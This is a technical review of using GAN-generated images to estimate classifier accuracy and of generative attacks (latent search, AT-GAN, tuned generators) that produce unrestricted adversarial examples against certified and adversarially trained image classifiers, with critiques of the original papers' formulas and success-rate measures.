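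| Task | Best score from the top three teams | GAN forecast |
|---|---|---|
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 52.59 | 62.62 |
| Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 | 25.86 | 33.51 |
| VGG on Fashion-MNIST | 16.23 | 30.25 |
| All-convolutional network on CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 34.57 | 53.56 |
| All-convolutional network on CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 57.81 | 52.80 |
| Network-in-Network on SVHN | 48.34 | 34.72 |

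The GAN forecast did best on four tasks and fell short on two, narrowly on one version of CINIC-10 and by a wide margin on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Zhang and colleagues used BigGAN's default CIFAR-10 settings throughout, and suggest that this may be why the forecast did so well on CIFAR-10 and similar data. Tuning the settings for the other datasets might have improved the results there.

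They left out the competition's two other tasks, which used the Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets datasets. Both have small training sets and very uneven class sizes, and GAN training did not work on them without a lot of adjustment. This is a serious gap, because people with few images have the most to gain from a test set they don't have to collect.

None of the tested generators was a plain AC-GAN. In their standard forms, they all use a projection discriminator instead of an auxiliary classifier. An AC-GAN would probably do worse because it is biased towards easy images. This bias may not inflate every classifier's score equally. If it did, the classifiers' ranking would stay the same and a fitted line would remove the error.

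An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how unequal such errors can be. Half of the CIFAR-100 ResNets in DEMOGEN were trained with random crops and horizontal flips, and half without. When the GAN was trained with this augmentation applied only to the real images, synthetic accuracy stayed close to test accuracy for the ResNets trained with augmentation but differed widely from it for the others. Training the GAN without augmentation removed the problem. The generator had probably learned to make crop-like distortions that only some of the classifiers could handle. Such a test set can give a worse classifier a higher score than a better one, even if every label is correct.

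### Why generated images behave like test images

It is surprising that the forecasts work, because the GAN learns from the same images as the classifier. If the generator copied its training images, synthetic accuracy would be close to training accuracy, which is usually higher than test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured whether the generated images were more like the training set or the test set.

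The researchers took the features that each of the 216 CIFAR-10 ResNets in DEMOGEN computes just before its final layer. For each class, they used the FID formula to compare the means and covariances of these features in two sets of images, then summed the results over the classes. By this measure, the generated images were consistently closer to the test images than the training images were. For all 162 networks with a training accuracy of at least 97%, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images. Well-trained classifiers of other designs gave the same result, so it doesn't depend on the classifier resembling the GAN's discriminator.

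The classifier may partly explain this result. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly tends to group their features unusually tightly. It has not been fitted to new images, whether they come from a camera or a generator, so their features would be grouped less tightly. Generated images would then resemble test images in the feature space, even if they looked more like the training images to a person. This would also be consistent with the result being clearest for well-trained networks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

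It is also unclear why the generator doesn't copy its training images. Arora and colleagues (2017) showed that a generator can satisfy any discriminator of limited size with a small number of distinct images, which could even be training images. So nothing in the GAN objective prevents copying, which would ruin the accuracy forecast. Zhang and colleagues point out that a generator learns only through the discriminator's gradients, and that recovering images from gradients is hard. This may be why it doesn't copy, but they know of no theory that fully explains their results.

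Closeness in this sense also doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because losing a rare style hardly changes it or FID.

### The same number as a test of the generator

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, used the same calculation to judge the generator, as Odena and colleagues had done with Inception. Their GAN-test score is the accuracy, on generated images, of a classifier trained on real ones. A score well below the classifier's accuracy on real images means the generated images are poor, and one well above it suggests that the GAN has memorised its training set. An AC-GAN may also score high because of its bias towards easy images.

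On MNIST, a four-layer network scored 99.3% on real test digits and 99.2% on digits from SNGAN, a GAN with a projection discriminator. The results on colour pictures were very different. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on real images.

| Source of the test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.8% | 69.4% |
| SNGAN | 87.3% | 59.4% |
| WGAN-GP, 10 million parameters | 85.0% | 40.4% |
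| WGAN-GP, 2.5 million parameters | 80.7% | 4.3% |
| DCGAN | 58.2% | 2.4% |

WGAN-GP and DCGAN are the models here most similar to the AC-GAN. WGAN-GP's discriminator also predicts the class, as an AC-GAN's does, and the DCGAN is the class-conditional version from Odena and colleagues' work. A classifier with 69.4% accuracy looks barely better than guessing when tested on the DCGAN's CIFAR-100 images.

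These scores are all too low, although the bias towards easy images should make them too high. Bad images apparently outweighed that bias. The errors are also large. Even SNGAN missed the CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.5 points, which is about the standard error of an estimate from a random sample of only 22 labelled photographs.

The Shmelkov and Zhang results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues kept the generator fixed and compared many classifiers, using a newer and better GAN. Shmelkov and colleagues compared generators and found that the accuracy figure depends heavily on which generator supplies the images. FID is not a reliable way to choose a generator. On CIFAR-100, SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP both had an FID of 15.6, but their GAN-test scores differed by 19 points.

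GAN-test also does not measure variety, and neither does any other accuracy on generated images. A generator that had memorised one training image perfectly would score very well. To show this, Shmelkov and colleagues treated altered CIFAR-10 images as if a GAN had made them. Using only a subset of the images left GAN-test unchanged, but replacing random pixels with black or white ones reduced it from 82% to 15% as the share of replaced pixels rose from 1% to 20%.

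### Newer test sets, and corrections from real labels

Generated test sets have improved since then. *GenSyn10* (2026) copies CIFAR-10's format, with 60,000 images from three modern generators, 10,000 of them for testing. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 reach up to 96.86% accuracy on the generated images. This suggests that most of the labels are right, but gives little information about how hard the images are.

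*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) also found that classifiers trained on a diffusion model's images ranked similarly on generated and real test data. Shoshan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Model Selection*, suggest using generated images as the validation set when real data are scarce, which frees the real images for training. They found that adjusting the error measured on generated images to fit the real domain made it much more useful for choosing a model.

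Some researchers estimate an error rate, rather than a ranking, by combining generated data with a few real labels. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for tables instead of images, using CTGAN, a GAN for tables. They divided the space of possible examples into 500 cells, one around each of 500 real labelled examples, then looked for generated examples that would give the highest lower bound on f's error. When errors are counted as 0 or 1, a mistake on a generated example raises the bound only if f also misclassifies the real example in the same cell. So the real labels determine which cells' mistakes count, and the generator mostly determines how much weight each cell gets.

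On a bank marketing dataset, the eight classifiers had true error rates of 9.4% to 11.7%. Estimates from the generated data alone were about twice as high, at 18.4% to 24.3%. The corrected estimates, which are meant to be lower bounds, were 7.8% to 11.5%, and each was below the true value. On a census dataset, however, the uncorrected estimates were within 2.7 points of the true error rate for every classifier.

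The comparison favours the method in two ways. Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained CTGAN on the same data used to calculate the true error rates, which a researcher would not have in practice. They also deliberately gave the 500 real examples an unrepresentative mix of classes, so estimating the error directly from their labels overstated it. Weighting the examples by the true class proportions, where these are known, would have been a fairer baseline. The method also assumes that the generator puts about the right share of examples in each cell, so missing kinds of data remain a problem.

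*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines real and generated images to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes that should include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. One experiment used 15 real ImageNet images and 1,000 images from the generator FLUX for each of 30 classes to decide how long the lists should be. The method controls how often the lists miss the right class, but it doesn't estimate the classifier's accuracy.

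The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference, which looks like another natural correction. Suppose an automatic labeller puts f's error rate at 4% on a large set of unlabelled photographs. On a small set with human labels, the automatic estimate is also 4%, but the true rate is 5%. Adding the one-point difference to the estimate from the large set gives a corrected estimate of 5%. The method is unbiased because both sets come from the same distribution, so the automatic labeller is off by the same amount on average in each.

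Generated images break that assumption. If they are easier to classify than real ones, the automatic estimate on them might be 1%, and adding the one-point correction gives 2% when the real error rate is 5%. The correction accounts for the labeller's mistakes but not for the difference between generated and real images. To avoid this problem, the researcher needs a large set of unlabelled real images, which would make the generator unnecessary.

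## Searching an AC-GAN for images a classifier gets wrong

A good classifier gets few randomly generated digits wrong, so people have to look through many images to find its mistakes. Song and colleagues searched for these mistakes directly, using a program that adjusts the latent vector until the target classifier f gives a wrong answer. People then judge what the image shows. The search produced thousands of readable digits that well-defended classifiers misread. The reported success rates, mostly between 84% and 92%, measure how often people accept the images that fooled f, not how often f fails.

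### The definition

Let O be the set of images that people recognise as belonging to the task, and o(x) the label that people give to image x. The set of unrestricted adversarial examples for f is

A_u = {x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

Small-perturbation examples form a subset of it:

A_p = {x in O : for some test image x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

The first definition is broad enough to include every ordinary mistake on a real image, so any imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples. The attack is interesting because it can make new ones on demand, even for networks trained to resist attack.

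### A sign error in the generator's objective

Song and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each image a score D(x), higher for images that look real, instead of a probability. If a(y|x) is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to label y, the objective that Song and colleagues print for the generator is

minimise −E[D(g(z, y)) − log a(y | g(z, y))]

Multiplying out the minus sign gives −E[D] + E[log a]. The first term is correct, because lowering it raises the realism score, but the second has the wrong sign. If the auxiliary classifier gives a requested 7 a probability of 0.9, log a is −0.1, and at a probability of 0.01 it is −4.6, so a generator that minimised this objective would learn to avoid the requested digit.

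The intended form is almost certainly

minimise −E[D(g(z, y)) + log a(y | g(z, y))]

This agrees with the original AC-GAN of Odena and colleagues, whose generator maximises L_C − L_S, and Shirvani gives the same sign. The printed formula also has an extra closing bracket. If that bracket belonged straight after the realism score, the minus sign before the logarithm would be correct. The experiments can't have used the printed version, because people recognised the requested digit in most of the images.

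### The loss and the search loop

The attacker chooses a label y to request and a wrong label t for f to output. The program then looks for a latent vector z, a list of m numbers, that lowers L_0 + λ_1 L_1 + λ_2 L_2, where

L_0 = −log f(t | g(z, y))

L_1 = (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0)

L_2 = −log a(y | g(z, y))

L_0 falls as f gives more probability to the wrong label. L_1 keeps z near its random starting point z⁰. Each number in z can move by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty rises in proportion to the distance. Song and colleagues included this term because without it the search might end at the same image every time. L_2 rises if the auxiliary classifier stops recognising the requested digit. The researchers hoped this classifier's mistakes would be largely unrelated to f's, so that it could keep the image in the right class while f misclassified it.

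In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and L_0 uses whichever wrong label f currently finds most probable.

The program starts by drawing z⁰ at random. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps, each changing z in the direction that lowers the loss, then generates the image and checks f's prediction. If f outputs t, the program keeps the image. Otherwise it discards the attempt and draws a new z⁰, as many times as necessary. (The printed pseudocode has the final assignment backwards, so taken literally it would never stop.)

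The weights on the terms differed between datasets. The weight λ_2 was 100 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces that f had to classify as female or male), but zero in every MNIST attack. The auxiliary classifier therefore helped to train the MNIST generator but had no part in the search, so the MNIST results provide no evidence that L_2 keeps labels correct.

It is also unclear how close the MNIST searches stayed to their starting points. The searches against one network used a λ_1 of 100 and a step size of 10. With plain gradient descent, as in the pseudocode, each step would move any latent number outside its free range back by 1,000/m. For a latent vector of 128 numbers, that is nearly eight standard deviations, far more than the free range of 0.1 on either side. Either the program limited the steps in a way the pseudocode omits, or these searches were not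 very local.

A second version of the attack adds noise to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The variable τ has one entry per pixel, and the program optimises it together with z. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel by more than ε_attack. The usual small-perturbation attack is a special case of this version in which the generator returns a stored test image, z is fixed, and only the noise is optimised.

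### One requested 7

Suppose the program requests a 7 and tries to make f output 1. The probabilities below are invented, but λ_1 = 50, λ_2 = 0 and ε = 0.1 are the values used in the targeted MNIST attack. The first image is a plain seven with a long top bar. The classifier f gives label 1 a probability of 0.001, so L_0 is 6.9. The latent vector has not moved, so L_1 is zero.

Over 500 steps, the top bar gets shorter and fainter. The latent numbers end up an average of 0.05 beyond their free range, which adds 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 to the total. f now gives label 1 a probability of 0.55, so L_0 has fallen to 0.6. The total has dropped from 6.9 to 3.1, and f outputs 1, so the program keeps the image.

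Five people then label the image. If four choose 7 and one chooses 1, the human label is 7 and the attack has succeeded. If four choose 1, the generator drew a one when asked for a seven, and f was right. When λ_2 is zero, no term in the loss favours the first result over the second. Turning the seven into a real one would also lower L_0, and only the generator's own training and the pull towards z⁰ make that less likely.

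With λ_2 at 100, as on SVHN, the loss would rise by about 9.5 if the auxiliary classifier's probability for 7 fell from 0.99 to 0.9. That is more than the entire gain from fooling f, so the search would have to find an image that f misclassifies while the auxiliary classifier's probability for 7 stays close to 1. On SVHN the auxiliary classifier could be fairly accurate, because the AC-GAN trained on the training, test and extra images, about 630,000, while f trained on 73,257.

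### Attacks on two certified networks

The first targets were two MNIST networks with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can make it misclassify more than 35% of the test images. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) lowered that bound to 5.8% with a deeper network.

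Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images per digit for each network, without added noise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each image with a digit, or with "N/A" if it was not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority of five votes determined the label. In a trial with ordinary MNIST images, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels. The table shows the percentage of fooling images that people assigned to the requested digit.

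| Requested digit | Raghunathan and colleagues | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The first network therefore misread roughly 8,660 readable digits, and the second roughly 8,880. This is convincing evidence that an attacker can produce failures in large numbers.

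The digit 1 is the big exception. For Raghunathan and colleagues' network, 517 of the 1,000 images requested as a 1 did not look like a 1 to people. The digit accounts for nearly two-fifths of all rejected images for each network, probably because a 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small addition can turn it into another digit or make it unrecognisable. The auxiliary classifier might have helped, but its weight was zero.

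Some of the majority labels are also uncertain, because all five workers agreed on only about half of the attack images across the three datasets. If f labels an image 1, three workers vote for 7 and two vote for 1, the image counts as a full success, although many people would have agreed with f.

### What the success rate measures

The search loop discards every attempt that fails to fool f, so every image the workers see has already produced a wrong answer, at least compared with the requested label. Song and colleagues write that 88.8% of their samples "are able to fool this defense", but the program selected all the samples for doing so. The 88.8% is the share that workers assigned to the requested digit.

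Suppose the program needs 11,000 starting points to collect 10,000 fooling images for one network, and a million to collect the same number for another. If people accept 8,880 images from each set, both attacks have a success rate of 88.8%, but the search found a valid failure from 81% of starting points for the first network and 0.9% for the second. Song and colleagues do not report the number of restarts, so their results could fit either network.

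The success rate depends at least as much on the generator as on the classifier. If the generator always drew the requested digit, the rate would be 100% against any classifier the search could fool at all. A classifier that is harder to fool might have a lower rate because the search may have to distort the image until it really shows another digit, and people then reject the image.

So these figures can't be used to rank the two certified networks. Wong and Kolter's network has the better certificate and makes fewer errors on real test digits (1.8% compared with 4.2%), yet the attack succeeds against it slightly more often. Later work has still treated the attack's success rate as a benchmark. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), for example, describes its own attack's 80% success rate as roughly comparable to the 88.8%.

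### Why the certificates still hold

Each certificate covers one test image x and proves that f gives the same answer for every image within 0.1 of x at every pixel. Raghunathan and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how far changes of this size can raise a wrong label's score above the right one's. Wong and Kolter draw a convex region around all the outputs these changes could produce and check that the same label scores highest everywhere in it. Both calculations overestimate what an attacker can do, so the guarantee holds.

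A generated 7 is usually far outside these limits. Moving a pen stroke one pixel to the left can turn a pixel at its edge from white to black. That is a change of 1, and the certificate only covers changes of up to 0.1. A new digit written by a real person would normally be outside the limits too. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out mistakes on either kind of digit, and finding thousands of generated digits that the classifier gets wrong doesn't contradict it.

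One could calculate a certificate around a generated image, but it wouldn't help much. If f classifies the 7 as a 1, the certificate might only show that f also classifies every nearby image as a 1. Wong and Kolter note that a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a certified region.

Song and colleagues list their 88.8% beside the certified 5.8%, which makes the defence look much worse than it is. The 5.8% is an upper limit on the share of real test images that an attacker can get misclassified with small changes, whereas the 88.8% is a share of generated images that the program chose because f disagreed with their labels. They say that the defence is not broken, because they consider a different threat. A reviewer of the paper still called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked them to say more clearly that it was not a fair evaluation of the defences.

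### Whether people noticed the attack

An attacker could also fool the certified networks by making larger changes to real digits. For comparison, Song and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises f's error while keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. They raised the limit until PGD fooled the networks about as often as their own attack appeared to. PGD's success rate was 86.0% on Raghunathan and colleagues' network at a limit of 0.31, and 83.5% on Wong and Kolter's at a limit of 0.2.

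People then saw pairs of images, one altered or generated and the other an untouched MNIST digit, and were asked which was the fake. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | PGD images identified | AC-GAN attack images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The AC-GAN images were harder to spot, but people still did far better than chance. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for about 54% and 56% of the AC-GAN pairs. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing images on people, reports that six newer attacks also failed to produce images that people don't notice.

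It is unclear how much of this the search caused, because the test did not include ordinary AC-GAN digits, which people might have identified nearly as often. One of the paper's reviewers argued that the PGD images were also easy to spot for a trivial reason. MNIST digits have a plain black background, and PGD covers it with grey speckle, though the digit still looks normal. The reviewer thought Song and colleagues' own images looked distorted too.

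An image that looks fake can still have the right label, but the odder it looks, the less a classifier's mistake on it matters if the classifier will only be used on ordinary handwriting.

### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Certified training took a lot of computation and did not yet work on larger datasets, so Song and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained networks. These attacks were targeted, with 100 images for each pair of requested and wrong labels. Madry and colleagues had released the MNIST network. The other two were ResNets, a common design for image classifiers.

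| Network | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | AC-GAN attack, no noise | AC-GAN attack, with noise | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.3 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 0.03 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.03 |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the PGD column directly with their own, because PGD was untargeted and restricted to small changes. The success rates also have different denominators. PGD's rate is calculated over a given set of real images, including those on which it fails, whereas the AC-GAN attack has unlimited attempts and only the images that people reject lower its rate. The success rates of 10.4% for PGD and 85.2% for the AC-GAN attack therefore don't show that the AC-GAN attack is eight times as effective.

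The SVHN network was also not very robust, since PGD fooled it on 59.9% of images. The other two networks are better tests of the claim that resistance to small perturbations does not prevent other failures. For both, the search found many images that people assigned to the requested class.

Added noise had no consistent effect on the share of images that people accepted. It raised the share by 7.4 points on SVHN, lowered it by 4.4 on CelebA and barely changed it on MNIST. Any effect on how easily the program could fool f would change the number of restarts, not these percentages. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that noise leaves the image looking the same, because people picked out 92.9% of the PGD images at almost the same level, 0.31.

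These networks had trained on images with small perturbations, and a reviewer suggested that training on the generated images would be a more natural defence. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports that adversarial training quickly stops this attack, because the classifier can learn the images that a fixed generator makes.

### Do the images fool other classifiers?

The attacks so far require full access to f because they compute gradients through it. An attacker without access could generate images that fool one network and hope they also fool another. Song and colleagues tested this with the images from the targeted attack on the Madry network, keeping only those that people had labeled as the requested digit. The table gives the accuracy of several networks on these images.

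| Network | No attack | Attack images, no noise | Attack images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network (attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

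The zeros are true by construction. Without noise, the adversarially trained ResNet gives 93.7% of the digits the same label that people do, although all of them fool the Madry network. The ResNet had no part in the search or the human vote, so its agreement with people means that most of the images probably do show the requested digit. It also suggests that the search mostly found peculiarities of the Madry network, not digits that any classifier would struggle with.

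Even so, the ResNet's error rate rose from 0.6% to 6.3%, so some of the images are evidently hard for more than one network. The certified networks did worse. With noise, Wong and Kolter's network misclassified 37% of the images. This does not violate its certificate either, because the noise alone can be three times as large as the certificate allows.

The comparison lacks a proper control, such as the ResNet's accuracy on random AC-GAN digits with human labels. The "no attack" figures appear to come from real digits, since Raghunathan and colleagues report a 4.2% error rate on the MNIST test set, which matches the 95.8% here. The drop from 99.4% to 93.7% therefore combines two changes, from real digits to generated ones and from typical generated digits to those the Madry network misclassified. If the ResNet classifies only 95% of ordinary AC-GAN digits correctly, most of the drop is unrelated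 to the attack.

A network that resists these transferred images is not necessarily robust. The program never searched for images that fool the MNIST ResNet, and direct searches succeeded against the ResNets for SVHN and CelebA. A network with the Madry network's design but ordinary training correctly classified 95.1% of the images chosen to fool the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training may have created many of those weaknesses, but two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights might also disagree on these images. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

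### The linearity argument

Song and colleagues explain the attack by adapting the usual account of small perturbations, in which many tiny pixel changes add up. Take a classifier with two classes that chooses between them by the sign of a score, and suppose that the score is roughly linear in the latent vector:

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w·z + b

Shifting each of the m latent numbers by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε Σ|w_i|. Song and colleagues write this as ε·m, which is correct if the weights w_i have an average absolute value of 1. They argue that this change can alter the prediction because m is large.

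This argument is incomplete because the size of the weights matters as much as their number. A latent vector also has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, so there are fewer small effects to add up. The argument also assumes that the generator draws the right digit for every z. Under that assumption, any changed prediction is automatically a mistake by f, which is what the workers had to check.

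It also assumes that f is right at every starting point. Taken literally, this contradicts the conclusion, because the shifted vector, where f is wrong, is also a possible starting point. A linear score that isn't constant must cross zero somewhere. The assumption makes sense only if it means that f is right for most random starting points, and then the important quantity is how many it gets wrong.

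Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a result that fills this gap without assuming linearity. It holds for any classifier and any generator whose latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution. Fix the requested label at 7, and let p be the share of random latent vectors for which f disagrees with it. The share of latent vectors within a distance r of such a disagreement is then at least

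Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all latent vectors are within 2.33 of a disagreement, and at least 90% are within 3.61. These are short distances. A random vector of 128 numbers has a typical length of about 11.3, and moving each number by 0.21 covers a distance of 2.33.

A classifier can agree with the requested label on 99% of random samples and still disagree with the label of some image close to almost every starting point. A search could therefore succeed from 90% of starting points even if the classifier disagrees on only 1% of random samples.

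The bound is exact when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat in the latent space, as it would be for a linear score. With a boundary of any other shape, at least as many latent vectors lie within reach of a disagreement. Linearity is therefore the classifier's best case, so it can't be the underlying reason the attack works, though it may make gradient descent easier.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the nearby disagreement, and it counts cases where the generator drew the wrong digit. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers with low error rates must share many small perturbations that change both predictions. This does not conflict with the weak transfer to the ResNet, because a search aimed at only one of the networks may not find the shared perturbations.

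### The dimension argument

Song and colleagues offer an explanation for why most of the fooling images show the right digit. The generator turns a short latent vector into a large image, while the classifier turns a large image into a few scores. They argue that a function with few inputs and many outputs is less sensitive to small changes, so when the classifier's prediction differs from the requested label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator.

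Their support for this is a proposition about a random matrix W with m inputs and n outputs. Its entries are independent and no larger than K. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

A much simpler calculation gives a better bound than the proposition's. Each output is a sum of m terms, none of which can change by more than εK, so no output can change by more than εKm. That is exactly the second term of the proposition's bound, and it holds for every such matrix, without assuming independence or using probability. The proposition's bound falls as n increases, as the argument requires, but only because of its first term, which just makes the bound looser. So the proposition gives no reason to think that having more outputs makes a function more robust.

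The derivatives of a working generator are not independent. When a latent number makes a stroke thicker, neighbouring pixels brighten together, so their derivatives are strongly related. If the derivatives were independent, a small change in z would produce something like television static. Independence could be useful if the derivatives also averaged zero, because with many outputs, no single change to the inputs could then change all of them strongly at once, and the average effect would be smaller than εKm.

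The proposition also measures the wrong kind of robustness, because it limits the average change per pixel, and a very small average change can turn one digit into another. If removing the top bar of a 7 turns about 20 white pixels black, the average change over all 784 pixels is under 3%. Song and colleagues present the argument as one possible explanation that depends on strong assumptions, and they acknowledge they have not proved it for non-linear networks.

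The sizes of the latent vector and the image also cannot explain the differences between digits. For each certified network, the same generator, with the same dimensions, produced all ten digits, yet people accepted more than 96% of the images requested as an 8 and only about half of those requested as a 1.

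## Later attacks: trained generators and diffusion models

Latent search leaves the generator unchanged and looks for inputs that produce failures, so every new image needs a new search. In 2019 two teams instead adjusted the generator's weights until most random latent vectors gave an image that the target classifier f misclassified. More recent attacks use diffusion models, which make better images than the early GANs. All of these methods still need someone to check what the images show.

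### AT-GAN

The attack that Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, describe has two stages. The first is ordinary training of a GAN with an auxiliary classifier, much like the one Song and colleagues used. In the second stage, the program keeps a frozen copy of this generator, g₀, and continues to train another copy, g, on a weighted sum of two terms. One term falls as f moves towards a wrong answer. The other is the distance between the images that the two copies make from the same latent vector and label:

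‖g(z, y) − g₀(z, y)‖

If the frozen copy generates a 7, the tuned copy has to generate an image that is as close as possible to it but that f doesn't classify as a 7. The discriminator isn't used in this stage, so only the distance term keeps the image looking like a digit.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and on CelebA faces. They trained several network designs for each dataset, once normally and once with each of three kinds of adversarial training. They also ran Song and colleagues' latent search on the same networks. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the networks.

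| Dataset | Networks | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 43.6–87.8% | 90.0–99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 49.2–96.7% | 88.9–99.9% |
| CelebA | 12 | 81.6–99.2% | 95.8–99.6% |

AT-GAN had the higher rate on 39 of the 44 networks. Adversarial training against PGD made little difference. On one MNIST network trained this way, PGD succeeded 5.9% of the time and AT-GAN 91.4%.

Unlike Song and colleagues' rates, these count any image on which f disagrees with the requested label as a success, because nobody labelled the images. The figures for latent search must include failed searches, since otherwise they would all be 100%. They therefore help show how often a search fools f, which Song and colleagues did not report. But an AT-GAN image also counts as a success when the tuned generator draws the wrong digit and f classifies it correctly. Wang and colleagues relied on looking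 at samples, and in their own figure they mark some images from both attacks as unrealistic.

They also argue that AT-GAN's images follow almost the same distribution as real ones. They try to prove that if the distance between the two copies' images is always small, the KL divergence between the two distributions is small too. This doesn't follow, because the proof treats a small distance between two images as a small difference between two probability densities. In the earlier example of two parallel lines 0.001 apart, every point on one line is close to a point on the other, but the distributions share no points, so the KL divergence is infinite.

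The success rates also contradict the claim that the tuned generator has nearly the same output distribution as the original. Suppose f disagrees with the requested label on 2% of the original generator's images and on 98.7% of the tuned generator's. The total variation distance between the two joint distributions of images and requested labels is then at least 0.967, close to its maximum of 1. The tuned generator's images can still be close to ordinary ones in pixels, but that is a weaker claim.

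Wang and colleagues also tested closeness by mapping 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other. The classes stayed separate for AT-GAN and mixed together for the other attacks. This is little help in judging whether the distributions match, but it is some evidence that the images still resemble their requested classes.

AT-GAN's gain in speed is clearer. Once trained, it made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while latent search took at least two and a half minutes. These figures exclude the time spent tuning the generator, which might exceed the time saved for someone who needs only a few hundred images.

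### Keeping the discriminator in the loop

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues also tuned a generator against a fixed f, but they kept the discriminator and its ordinary GAN loss. An image only has to pass as real to the discriminator and can differ from any earlier image, so the generator has more freedom to find failures. They objected that AT-GAN's distance term restricts the search, and that its success rates were calculated as if every label were right.

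The attack term for an untargeted attack is f's score for the requested label minus its highest score for any other label, so it is negative when f is wrong. Simply adding this term to the GAN loss works badly because a step that makes the images more adversarial tends to make them less realistic. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the two terms' gradients while training a GAN from scratch, and found that the gradients gradually came to point in almost exactly opposite directions.

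They dealt with this in three ways. They trained the GAN normally before starting the attack, which reduced the conflict. They also replaced the sum with a product, s(GAN loss) · s(attack term), where

s(l) = 1 + e^l if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise

The function s flattens out below zero. If f gives a requested 7 a score of 4 for label 7 and 6 for label 1, the attack term is −2 and the slope of s is 0.14, compared with 1 for any image that f still gets right. So making a misclassified image even more misclassified reduces the loss only slightly. A random fraction of the training steps used this combined loss, and the rest used the GAN loss alone. When every step used the combined loss, f misclassified almost every image, but the images were visibly unrealistic.

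For the human evaluation, Dunn and colleagues attacked a certified MNIST network by Wong and Kolter and asked crowd workers to label the images it misclassified. On average, 80% of the labels matched the requested digit. Song and colleagues' 88.8% also covers only images that had fooled the classifier. However, they took majority votes of five workers, whereas the 80% seems to count single judgements, so the difference between the two figures means little.

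How often people accepted images of a given digit depended on the attack. With latent search against a Wong and Kolter network, they accepted 57.3% of the images requested as a 1 and 94.0% of those requested as a 3. With the tuned generator, they accepted 87% of the 1s and only 53% of the 3s. Low acceptance of a digit is therefore not simply a property of the digit or of the classifier.

Dunn and colleagues repeated the test on a network without a robust defence, and the share of correct labels rose from 80% to 90%. The generated images were also harder to spot. Workers asked to pick the generated digit out of ten missed it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the robust network (and 90% if the images had been perfectly realistic). This fits the earlier suggestion that fooling a stronger classifier takes more distortion, which leaves fewer images with correct labels.

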